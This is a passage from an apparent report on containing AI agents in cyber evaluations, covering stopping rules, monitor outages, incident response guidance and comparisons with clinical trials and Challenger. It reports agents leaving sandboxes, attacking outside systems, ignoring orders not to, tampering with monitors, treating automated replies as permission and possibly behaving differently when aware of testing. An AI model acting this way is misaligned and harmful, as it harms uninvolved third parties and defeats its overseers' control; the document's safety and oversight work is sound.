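| Severe | The agent leaves the sandbox or acts on an outsider's system, successfully or not | Halt the step | Pause the programme if other tests rely on the same containment |
| Loss of monitoring | The monitor or its log is silent for 60 seconds | Freeze every run it covers | Halt the step if the monitor isn't back within five minutes |
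| Loss of monitoring | The agent disables or alters the monitor | Halt the step | Pause every test that uses the same monitor |
| Unanswered alarm | Nobody on call responds within five minutes | Halt the step | Treat the alarm as real until someone has checked it |

Loss of monitoring needs its own trigger because there are no alerts either when the monitor has failed or when the agent is behaving well. In the example with 40 agents, a monitor outage from midnight to six would leave time for 2.4 severe actions. According to The Vanguard USA, the American guidance calls for shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

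Evaluators can automate this trigger by having the monitor send a signal every few seconds. The system that runs the agents freezes them when the signal stops. Railways use a similar safeguard in case a driver falls unconscious. The train brakes if the driver stops pressing a pedal.

### Stopping at the first severe event

Under the stopping rule, evaluators halt the step at the first severe event. They don't need to estimate how often such events occur, because the acceptable number is zero. Waiting for a second event would mean using another outsider to confirm the result.

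At the rate AISI recorded for Mythos 5, the first out-of-scope action would occur after about five runs on average. If AISI had run the agents one at a time with a live monitor, this rule would probably have ended the exercise early.

A stopping rule limits harm only after something has gone wrong, so tests with a plausible route to irreversible harm still need containment that blocks that route.

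### Counting minor events

Halting a step at the first minor event would make many tests impossible to finish, because capable agents will sometimes try to access a forbidden machine inside the practice network. The sandbox makes this harmless, but an agent that does it often may be ignoring the scope altogether. Evaluators therefore need a rule that distinguishes occasional attempts from frequent ones.

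Evaluators can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They check the results after every run and either halt, accept the set-up or continue. In this example, they find it acceptable if 1% of runs contain a minor event and want to halt if 5% do. A run with several minor events counts once.

They also choose to tolerate a 5% chance of halting when the true rate is 1%, and a 10% chance of accepting the set-up when the true rate is 5%.

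Suppose d of the first n runs contain an event. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of that particular sequence is 0.05^d × 0.95^(n − d). If it is 1%, the chance is 0.01^d × 0.99^(n − d). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a 5% rate explains the results:

R = 5^d × (0.95 ÷ 0.99)^(n − d)

R starts at 1. Each run with an event multiplies it by 5, and each clean run reduces it by about 4%. Wald's limits come from the two error rates:

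Halt when R ≥ 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

Accept when R ≤ 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105

The upper limit works because every sequence that leads to a halt is at least 18 times as likely at a 5% rate as at a 1% rate. Evaluators want a 90% chance of halting when the rate is 5%, so the chance of halting when the rate is 1% is at most 90% ÷ 18, or 5%. Similarly, every sequence that leads to acceptance is at most 0.105 times as likely at a 5% rate as at a 1% rate. If the chance of accepting is 95% when the rate is 1%, it is at most 0.105 × 95%, or 10%, when the rate is 5%.

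After two events and seven clean runs, R is 25 × 0.96⁷, or about 18.7 with the unrounded factor in place of 0.96, so a second event by run 9 halts the step. If the second event comes at run 10, R is just under 18 and the test continues. Repeating the calculation gives the full set of limits.

| Runs with an event so far | Halt if the latest came by run | Accept if there are no more by run |
|---|---|---|
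| 0 | – | 55 |
| 1 | – | 95 |
| 2 | 9 | 135 |
| 3 | 49 | 175 |
| 4 | 90 | 215 |

A team can apply this table without calculating anything. A single event never halts the step. The team can accept after 55 runs with no events, but if one event occurs in those runs, the team has to reach run 95 without another before accepting.

The error rates describe how often the method is wrong over many tests, not the chance that any one decision is wrong. The actual rates differ slightly from the planned ones because evaluators can only count whole runs. With these limits, evaluators would wrongly halt about 3% of set-ups with a 1% event rate and wrongly accept about 10% of those with a 5% rate.

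A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need 132 runs. The sequential test takes about 85 runs on average if the true rate is 1% and about 70 if it is 5%, though a single test can take more than 132.

Acceptance means only that the step can continue under its existing containment. The true rate could still be above 1%, because the 95% upper bound after 55 clean runs is 5.3%. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use this test for anything that could reach an outsider.

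The method also assumes that evaluators learn the result of each run before they decide whether to start the next. If agents run at the same time, evaluators can still use the limits by counting runs in the order they started, but they may halt the step later than the table suggests.

### False alarms and tests cut short

Severe actions are rare, so even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms about them. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a severe action, and the monitor catches 95% of such runs but also raises an alarm in 0.5% of the others. In 1,000 runs, evaluators should expect about one real alarm and five false ones.

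After a few false alarms, people start to assume that the next one is false too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Evaluators could require a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the test team before anyone dismisses a warning.

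A stopping rule that freezes a run and preserves its state can make false alarms less disruptive, because someone can read the relevant part of the log and let the agent continue after a few minutes. Raising the monitor's threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real events.

Stopping runs also distorts the test's results. Suppose an agent solves a task in 20 of 100 runs and fails in 60, while the monitor ends the other 20. Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate of 20%. Leaving them out gives 25%, but this assumes that the interrupted agents would have done as well as the rest. They might have done better, since the persistence that helps an agent solve hard tasks may also lead it out of scope. If all 20 had succeeded, the rate would be 40%.

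Evaluators should report the range from 20% to 40% and use the upper figure when they choose safeguards. If the range is too wide to support a decision, they can fix the task or environment and rerun the test. Letting the agents continue out of scope would give a more precise figure, but it would defeat the purpose of the stopping rule.

A halted step can mislead in the other direction, by making misbehavior look more common than it is. Two events in nine runs give an observed rate of 22%, but the sequential test has shown only that the results fit a 5% rate much better than a 1% rate. Evaluators who quote 22% as an estimate will probably overstate the true rate, because they stopped just after events occurred.

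### Defining an event before it happens

Evaluators tempted to excuse a warning sign at a gate will also be tempted to excuse an event that could halt a step. Each excuse may be reasonable, but together they can make a stopping rule useless. If reviewers excuse half the events, a 5% event rate looks like 2.5%, and the chance of accepting the set-up rises from 10% to about 60%.

OpenAI reports that AISI classed GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the practice range and the task did not require them. The first condition is easy to check from a log. The second is harder, since people can argue for days about what a difficult task requires, and a faulty task may have no permitted solution. An attack on a third party is also just as harmful when the evaluators' mistake made it necessary to complete the task. Evaluators should therefore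 use only the first condition in a stopping rule and leave the second to the investigation.

The definition should also depend on what the agent did, not on whether anyone was harmed. GPT-5.6 Sol put harmful code on a server on the public internet, but the set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that the intended kind of system ever contacted it. A definition based on outcomes might miss this case, even though the agent had already acted outside the test and only its own technical failure kept the attack from working.

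The definitions in stopping rules will sometimes need changing, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. To avoid loosening a definition just to keep a run going, evaluators can apply the looser version only to later steps and stop the current step under the old one. They can apply a tighter definition immediately.

### Why an instruction is not a stopping rule

Evaluators should still tell the agent what it may and may not do. Anthropic now asks for every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, unlike the claim in Anthropic's earlier prompts that there was no internet access. A clear scope also makes it easier to decide whether an action counts as an event.

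But an instruction works only if the agent follows it, and in AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit order not to. The system that ends a run must therefore be outside the agent's control and work without its cooperation. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, likewise cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. Evaluators can test both during the rehearsal by ending a run while the older model is mid-task, then checking that its credentials no longer work.

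## Containment, notification and restart after a stop

A stopped agent may have left a program running on somebody's server, opened accounts under false names, or copied a password that still works. Evaluators have to deal with any such problems while they check whether other runs have the same fault.

### The first hours

After a stop, evaluators should start with the related runs, because other agents may be about to do the same thing. The American agencies' October guidance, as National Law Review summarises it, calls for operators to shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and check whether the paused agents took part or had the same gap in their controls. Evaluators need to define "similar" before the test. A cautious definition covers every agent that shares a model, sandbox or network with the affected agent, or that could have read a message from it.

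People will want to understand an alert before they stop forty runs because of it, but OpenAI limits how long they can take. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The activity could still continue for up to an hour, long enough for 12 severe actions in the earlier example with 1,200 agents.

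Evaluators then isolate the machines. It's better to cut a machine's network connection and freeze it than to switch it off, because switching it off erases its memory. But an agent that has signed in to a cloud service may have left something running there, and a firewall around the original machine won't stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May NIST workshop raised this problem and discussed containing agents through their permissions. Evaluators therefore need a list of every credential the agent received or took. They can revoke their own immediately, but they have to ask the owners to revoke the rest.

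Under the American guidance, operators should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), any intermediate versions, the test environment, the logs, and the actions that the controls rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they did no harm, but they show what the agent tried before it found a way through. An agent can act differently when evaluators repeat the run, so they may not see the behaviour again.

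People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps them should come from a different family than the agent, probably because a closely related model may accept the agent's excuses. One of Anthropic's own monitors would have accepted the agent's excuses about the malicious package.

Preserved evidence can itself be dangerous because the logs may contain a working attack or someone's medical records. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their evidence-preservation practices with their privacy and data-retention rules before an incident. A sealed copy that only a few investigators can open, with a date for destroying it, would address most of these concerns.

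Cleaning up outside the sandbox is harder because most of what the agent touched belongs to someone else. Evaluators can shut down a server the agent rented, but they can't sign in to a victim's computer to delete a malicious file, because that would also be unauthorized access. Instead, they have to tell the owner exactly what to look for. If the agent used a flaw in someone's software, they also have to report the flaw to the software's maker.

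### Telling the people affected

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists long delays. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Mitiga has an interest in making victims worry, but these delays do real damage to an investigation. An organisation that keeps its access logs for 60 days would have deleted the record of a break-in well before day 84.

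Evaluators should therefore send a first notice before they understand everything. It can list the times, the addresses the agent used, the accounts it touched, the credentials to change, and the name of someone who will answer the phone at night. Evaluators can mark unconfirmed details and correct them later. Under the American guidance, operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victim's own investigators, and notify organisations whose systems the agent used on the way to its final target, which evaluators might otherwise forget. In the Hugging Face incident, these organisations would include the four other services where agents compromised accounts.

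Legal deadlines may speed up notification. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. But a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't shorten the weeks before anyone notices an incident.

### The American and Australian guidance

The American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, written by NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence with the NSA and CISA. (An executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov.) The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

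| Stage | Practice | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | The least access the task needs, single-use machines, and a short list of permitted addresses behind a monitored gateway |
| | 2. Organisational readiness | Drills, severity scores, and a channel through which outsiders can report a problem |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, the software around it, the machine and the network |
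| | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keeping agents away from monitors and logs, and treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Time-stamped logs that nobody can quietly alter |
| | 6. Shutdown | Ending affected runs, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilding the environment and testing it before any agent restarts |
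| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notices, timelines and transcripts |
| | 9. Government | Reports the law requires, then voluntary ones on incidents and near misses |
| | 10. The public | Details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The shutdown policies should also cover failures of the controls, so that a hole in a sandbox is a reason to stop even if no agent has used it.

Practice 7 contains the most useful advice on restarting. Operators should:

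- rebuild the model, software and settings from copies they have verified;
- patch or report every flaw the agent exploited;
- confirm that the monitors, logs, address list, permissions and shutdown mechanism all work;
- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- write down the decision to restart and the risk they are accepting.

The replay is the most demanding of these because it tests the repair against what actually happened. Evaluators can feed the agent's recorded actions to the new controls, which takes few resources and shows whether the controls would block that exact sequence. Or they can restart the agent shortly before the harmful action, in a closed copy of the environment, which also shows what it does when its first route fails. Even if the controls blocked the agent in all thirty of thirty such restarts, the upper bound on the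 failure rate would still be 9.5%, so the outer boundary has to hold as well.

If developers respond to an incident during training by penalising only the misbehaviour their monitor caught, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. Under the guidance, recovery procedures should neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, covers tests of AI in cyber security, especially those where the model has tools, credentials or network access, or where evaluators have reduced its safeguards. The American practices are broader. They also cover training, and their examples of incidents include unauthorised payments and movements of machinery.

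The two documents also emphasise different stages. Australia's four key actions are to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, limit its permissions, test the emergency shutdown, and fix weaknesses using lessons from earlier incidents. The Australian guidance discusses incident response planning, but none of its four actions concerns telling outsiders, whereas three of the ten American practices do. The Australian guidance is probably the better starting point for a company testing a security product for the first time, but the American practices are more useful after an agent has escaped.

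A TechRadar article objects that the American document addresses only organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that none of the victims was doing either when an agent reached it. The article recommends that potential victims keep their own logs where the agent can't reach them, and treat the agent's account as a claim rather than evidence. The advice is sensible, but it shifts some of the work onto people who never agreed to the test. Evaluators should assume that outsiders have not followed it.

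### Searching earlier runs

A fault that appears in one run may have been present for months. To find the other runs it affected, evaluators need to know each run's model version, prompt, tools, safeguards, machine software and network rules. The NIST workshop report likewise highlights detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov.

Suppose an evaluator has done 60,000 runs in a year and discovers that one firewall setting was wrong. With good records, it finds that 2,000 runs used that setting. At 15 minutes per transcript, people can read them all in 500 hours. Without the records, all 60,000 transcripts need checking, which would take 15,000 hours, so the evaluator will use an AI model to do most of the reading and will miss some cases.

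The record has to show what the evaluators measured as well as what they intended. Anthropic's tests with Irregular were meant to have no internet access, so anyone checking only the planned settings would have cleared all of them. If someone had tested the connection before each run and saved the result, Anthropic's first search should have found the runs it missed.

Finding a fault helps only if the evaluator reports it. An evaluator that finds a mistake months after delivering its results has little to gain from reporting it, and by then the developer may be selling a model based on a wrong score. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and supplier responsibilities. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, they also stressed clear responsibilities across suppliers and access to useful evidence.

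A contract could oblige the evaluator to report, for two years after a test, any fault that might have exposed outsiders or changed a result. The evaluator would also have to keep the records and transcripts for that long and identify the affected runs. Evaluators who have to report their mistakes may stop looking for them, so the contract should set a penalty for concealing a fault and none for reporting one promptly. It could also require periodic searches for faults.

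The duty should apply to developers too. If Anthropic had owed every outside tester of its models a warning within hours of finding its first three incidents, AISI might have closed its internet connection in time. (Anthropic may have warned AISI privately, but AISI's account gives no sign of it.)

### Two pauses compared

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | The highest-risk cyber evaluations | External cyber evaluations of pre-release models, and internal ones more briefly |
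| How long | Late July to about 1 October, roughly nine weeks | From 23 July, with resumption announced on 31 August, so under six weeks |
| What came before the restart | Tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments | New safeguards, including a classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access |

In August, AISI publicly committed to its three changes before it knew how long they would take, which made it harder to declare the work finished early. It describes the changes as the first phase of a longer effort and still withholds internet access by default. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

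AISI's longer pause doesn't show that it was more careful than Anthropic. AISI had let its agents onto the internet on purpose, so it had to change how it made decisions about risk as well as repair its systems. Anthropic's most urgent problem was an unintended connection, which is quicker to close.

Both sets of conditions mainly describe work to complete. A condition such as "We have added real-time monitoring" is easier to satisfy than one that requires a test result, such as "the monitor stopped the July agent in 30 replays out of 30". An evaluator should prefer restart conditions that require test results, and should write them on the day of the stop, before anyone knows which ones will be inconvenient.

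During its pause after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. This approach is useful because stopping all work equally would also delay the research needed to end the pause.

After any of these pauses, evaluators should treat the repaired environment as new. They should repeat the rehearsal, then pass the interrupted step's gate before resuming that step, starting with a sentinel run.

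### The cost for small evaluators

AISI had several teams working on its changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It thinks such costs fall hardest on small evaluators. Some costs grow with the amount of testing. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Other costs are nearly the same for everyone. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five people working 35 hours a week, before allowing for holidays. That is half the staff of a ten-person group but a very small share of a large developer's.

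If small evaluators give up dangerous tests, developers will do more of the checking themselves. Several small groups could instead share a secure site and its night shift, or use a government site. Working inside the developer's systems would be even cheaper, but the developer would then control the logs of a test that might embarrass it.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers and hopes to work out good practice with them. When practices are voluntary, a small, careful evaluator can lose contracts to a cheaper group that does not staff a night shift.

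### A test after the restart

On 1 December, two months after it resumed, AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network had three separately managed parts, for the business, its administrators and its researchers, and AISI did not plant an attack route through it.

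Each model started on a machine with network access but no account at the company, and had to take control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

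The models' safeguards were off. The company's computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI was available to respond to an attack. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router let a model fake connections that appeared to come from inside the company. The model could then reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. The result therefore shows what the models could do from a better starting position than AISI intended. They might have got through the outer layer anyway, but these runs don't show whether they would have.

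Common pre-run checks would probably have missed this. Trying to reach the internet from the agent's machine tests the outer boundary, but the fault was inside the range. Having a person complete the task by the intended route doesn't show that the shortcuts are closed. The NCSC helped with the design, but the router didn't match it. A rehearsal with a weaker model might not have helped either, since Sol never solved the range.

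Evaluators should therefore test, from the agent's machine, whether they can reach any service that should be out of reach at the start, including with forged addresses. They should also read the first successful transcript before starting more runs, to see which route the agent took. A similar mistake in a router at the edge of the sandbox could let an agent out, and the models now under test are much better at finding such mistakes than Sol was in July.

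## Where the clinical idea of tolerance fails

Tolerance has two medical meanings, and neither transfers well to AI agents. Tolerability is how far a patient can bear a dose without unacceptable side effects. Acquired tolerance is the weakened reaction that immunotherapy aims for. An evaluation team that repairs its sandbox and then completes every step without an incident may want to say that the outside world tolerated the test. In the first sense, this would mean that the harm from the test stayed within an acceptable limit. In the second, it would mean that the earlier steps made the later ones safer.

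### Harm to people outside the test

A cancer patient who joins a dose-finding trial accepts the risk of side effects, partly because the drug might help. The programmer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick into accepting malicious code had not agreed to any risk and had nothing to gain. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had approached. That was the right thing to do, but it could not replace consent given beforehand.

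Medicine does protect bystanders in infection-challenge trials, where doctors deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. Volunteers can't consent on behalf of the people they might infect, so when researchers in London gave 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 29 the virus that causes Covid-19 in 2021, they kept them in a high-containment hospital unit for at least two weeks. About half of the volunteers became infected, and they shed live virus for about ten days on average.

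The London researchers kept bus drivers from being exposed to the virus rather than measuring how much of it they could tolerate. Evaluators can do the same by setting an outer boundary that holds whatever the agent does. This approach is a better model for them than the oral food challenge.

But quarantine works because doctors know how a virus travels, roughly how long a person stays infectious, and how to test for it. A virus doesn't look for a way out of the building, whereas OpenAI's agents did something close to that when they got out through a flaw that nobody had listed. Challenge researchers also mostly use infections that clear up on their own or respond to treatment, and nobody runs such a trial with Ebola. Evaluators likewise have to apply an exclusion criterion before they think about steps.

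### Harm that nobody can treat, or notice in time

An allergist has epinephrine within reach if a patient reacts badly, but whether evaluators have any remedy depends on what the agent did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Fixing the vulnerability wouldn't let Australia recall any copies of those files.

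The allergist's two-hour wait after the last dose is also based on long experience of how quickly people react to food. Evaluators have no comparable figure. Detection took up to three days at AISI and about seven months in Anthropic's January case, and a program left on a stranger's server could sit idle for longer than either. If evaluators waited seven months between steps, the seven-step cyber sequence described earlier would include three and a half years of waiting, and the model would be obsolete before step 4.

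Looking for harm is better than waiting for it. Evaluators can list everything that left the sandbox during a step, including messages, files, accounts and purchases, and check each item. In an offline test the list should be empty. If it is, and the record is complete, they don't need a waiting period for harm to outsiders. They still have to deal with anything dangerous that stayed inside, such as a working attack program in the logs.

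A food challenge also has a nurse present, who responds if a child says her throat itches. In AISI's simulations, nobody was there to answer the agent's questions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) looks closely at ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early testing. Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs of these scenarios, and each time the test software automatically told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of the runs, Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

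Replies of this kind are standard in agent tests, according to Souly and colleagues. They are also easy to change. The software could refuse by default or freeze the run until a person has read the request. Neither change would help with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, which never asked.

### Ability is not a dose

Cancer researchers assume that a higher dose is at least as risky as a lower one. That assumption may not hold for AI models if each new release is treated as a slightly larger dose of ability. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise in 100 simulated challenges.

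| Developer | Model, in order of release | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's models fit the medical assumption. Souly and colleagues found the same order in an earlier round, with rates of 0%, 6% and 29%. Anthropic's models don't fit it, because their rate of attempted attacks rises steeply and then falls sharply. If evaluators had trouble with Mythos 5.1 and went back to Mythos 5 as the lower dose, they would raise that rate two-hundredfold.

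Awareness of being tested may explain some or all of the fall in these rates among Anthropic's models. Astra's rate may be too high, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and so may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. The continual reassessment method needs a curve that researchers can trust to rise, and nobody can currently draw one for AI models, even if the true risk does rise with ability in both families.

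The two zeros in the table also mean different things. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think models that hold back for practical reasons might attack more often where attacking is easier. In a drug trial, a dose without side effects is some evidence that patients can tolerate a slightly higher one. A model that stopped because it couldn't open an email account provides no such evidence, since a slightly more capable model, or the same model with a less strict email provider, would get past the obstacle.

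Small changes to the set-up can matter as much as a new model. On the ten worst scenarios, Astra attempted the most severe action in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the figure fell to 4 of 49, about a sixth of the earlier rate. Rewording a drug's label does not make the drug that much safer.

### Subjects that affect each other, or the test

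One patient's rash doesn't give the next patient a rash, so thirty patients provide thirty separate pieces of evidence. Thirty agents that leave each other accounts and instructions don't, because one agent can influence what the others do. Infectious diseases pose the same problem, so vaccine researchers sometimes assign whole villages to a treatment instead of individuals and count each village as one piece of evidence. Evaluators have to count each group of agents that can communicate in the same way.

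Patients can also react to the test itself. A nervous child may feel sick after eating a harmless biscuit, so some food challenges hide the food in something else and include a placebo, without telling the patient or the doctor which is which. Evaluators also want to blind the models they test, but they can't easily check whether they have succeeded. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have had the information all along without writing it down. An allergist whose patients guessed the placebo that often could ask them when they guessed, and would have some reason to believe the answer.

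### The rate nobody has agreed

Cancer researchers set an acceptable rate of side effects, but nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of harm to people outside the evaluation. Borrowing a figure from a safer branch of medicine doesn't help much.

In the study of healthy volunteers that Bonate and colleagues cite, about 0.1% had serious adverse events related to the drug. If Anthropic had accepted that rate, 141 of its 141,006 runs with possible internet access could have harmed outsiders. Its first review found six, a rate more than twenty times lower, yet its agents still got into the systems of three organisations. A rate per run is a poor limit when a developer can do a hundred thousand runs and a single run can expose hundreds of people's data.

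It is possible in principle to set a limit on risks to strangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industrial site should normally impose on a member of the public. But a public body chose that figure, not the sites' owners, and the figure limits a person's total risk over a year rather than the risk from each hour of operation.

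Suppose a public body did the same for AI tests and allowed one break-in every ten years across the whole field. If evaluators did a million runs a year with some route to the internet, the limit would be one break-in per ten million runs. To be 95% confident from experience alone that they were meeting it, they would need about 30 million runs without a break-in. They could meet such a limit only by making a break-in impossible or nearly so, as quarantine does.

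### Why the world does not build up tolerance

Oral immunotherapy can work because the same immune system is exposed to every dose and changes in response. Nothing in a graded evaluation changes in this way. The early steps run inside a sandbox, so they have no effect on the systems outside it. For example, thirty clean offline runs don't make a hospital's forgotten server any harder to break into.

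The model usually doesn't change between runs either, because evaluators start each run from the same weights. Within a single long run, its judgment can even get worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as Mythos 5 got further into the task, it more often described the real maintainer as simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

Outsiders sometimes learn from an incident. A company may fix the flaw an agent used, and a software library may start checking uploads more carefully. AISI published its report partly so that others could learn from it. But these are repairs, which happen only if somebody notices the problem and does the work. Each repair covers only one flaw, and the next model may find another. An unnoticed incident can make outsiders easier to attack, for instance if the agent leaves behind an account that later agents can use.

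The evaluators are the ones who get used to the risk. AISI admits it was slow to revisit its earlier judgment about open internet access, and each uneventful exercise would have made the setting feel more ordinary.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The classic study of how an organisation gets used to danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one booster rocket. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, had added heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

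The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance, the process by which departures from a safety standard become normal practice. She found that engineers repeatedly saw signs of danger, and that each time NASA officially acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. At each review, people compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time, so the standard for what was acceptable moved from cautious in 1977 to very risky in 1986 without anyone noticing how far it had moved.

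Vaughan doesn't think the managers were reckless. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced them that flying was safe. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her conclusion that engineers and managers together reached a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". NASA's people were careful, so evaluators can't count on avoiding the same problem by hiring careful people.

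They also had less evidence than they thought. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, 24 safe returns are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight. NASA was also in effect counting the flights with damaged seals as successes, although they were near misses.

AISI's case only partly resembles NASA's, because NASA's standard slipped while the seals stayed much the same, whereas AISI kept its standard as the models improved. AISI also says it had never seen an agent aim social engineering at real people before July, so as far as anyone knows, it had not spent years explaining away the same warning. In August it said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed, and finding some would make the comparison with NASA closer. The warnings it did have were less direct, such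 as cheating in its cyber tests and the news about Hugging Face.

The two kinds of drift need different remedies. Putting an expiry date on every permission addresses AISI's drift, because someone then has to re-examine a judgment that nobody has questioned. Expiry dates would not have helped NASA, which reviewed the seals repeatedly. It needed to judge them against the original standard instead of the latest one. At each gate, evaluators could compare the current criteria with the original ones and have someone from outside the team explain every difference.

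### What evaluators can keep from medicine

The staggered start carries over from drug trials almost unchanged. Whether or not risk rises with ability, a sentinel run spares the other agents' potential victims if a problem is common and appears quickly. It also costs less than in a drug trial, because five volunteers don't have to stay in a clinic for an extra day. But one clean run can create a false sense of security, just as one healthy volunteer can.

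Preset stopping rules and independent monitoring boards carry over from clinical trials because they guard against people who want to continue, and evaluators want to continue as much as doctors do. But a trial's board mainly protects the participants, while an evaluation board needs someone, such as an open-source maintainer or the head of security at a hospital, to represent people who aren't participants.

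Evaluators should also stop accepting a set rate of harm, trusting a fixed waiting period, and assuming that the previous step is safe to return to. They would do better to replace the word "tolerated" with a specific statement, such as "We saw no out-of-scope action in 30 offline runs at these settings". This is longer, but less likely to be mistaken for a claim about runs with internet access.

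### Releasing modified organisms

European law on genetically modified organisms deals with a danger closer to that of an escaped agent. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) notes that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, with effects that may be irreversible. Under its "step by step" principle, developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that they can take the next. A new maize might move from a sealed greenhouse to a small plot and then to larger fields. It needs satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect before anyone considers selling it.

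The directive has no equivalent of a maximum tolerated dose. According to its preamble, an authority should consent only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe for people and the environment. The preamble also recommends granting the first permission to sell a product for a fixed period, and letting the authority revise all the conditions at renewal. AISI's permission for open internet access had no such expiry date.

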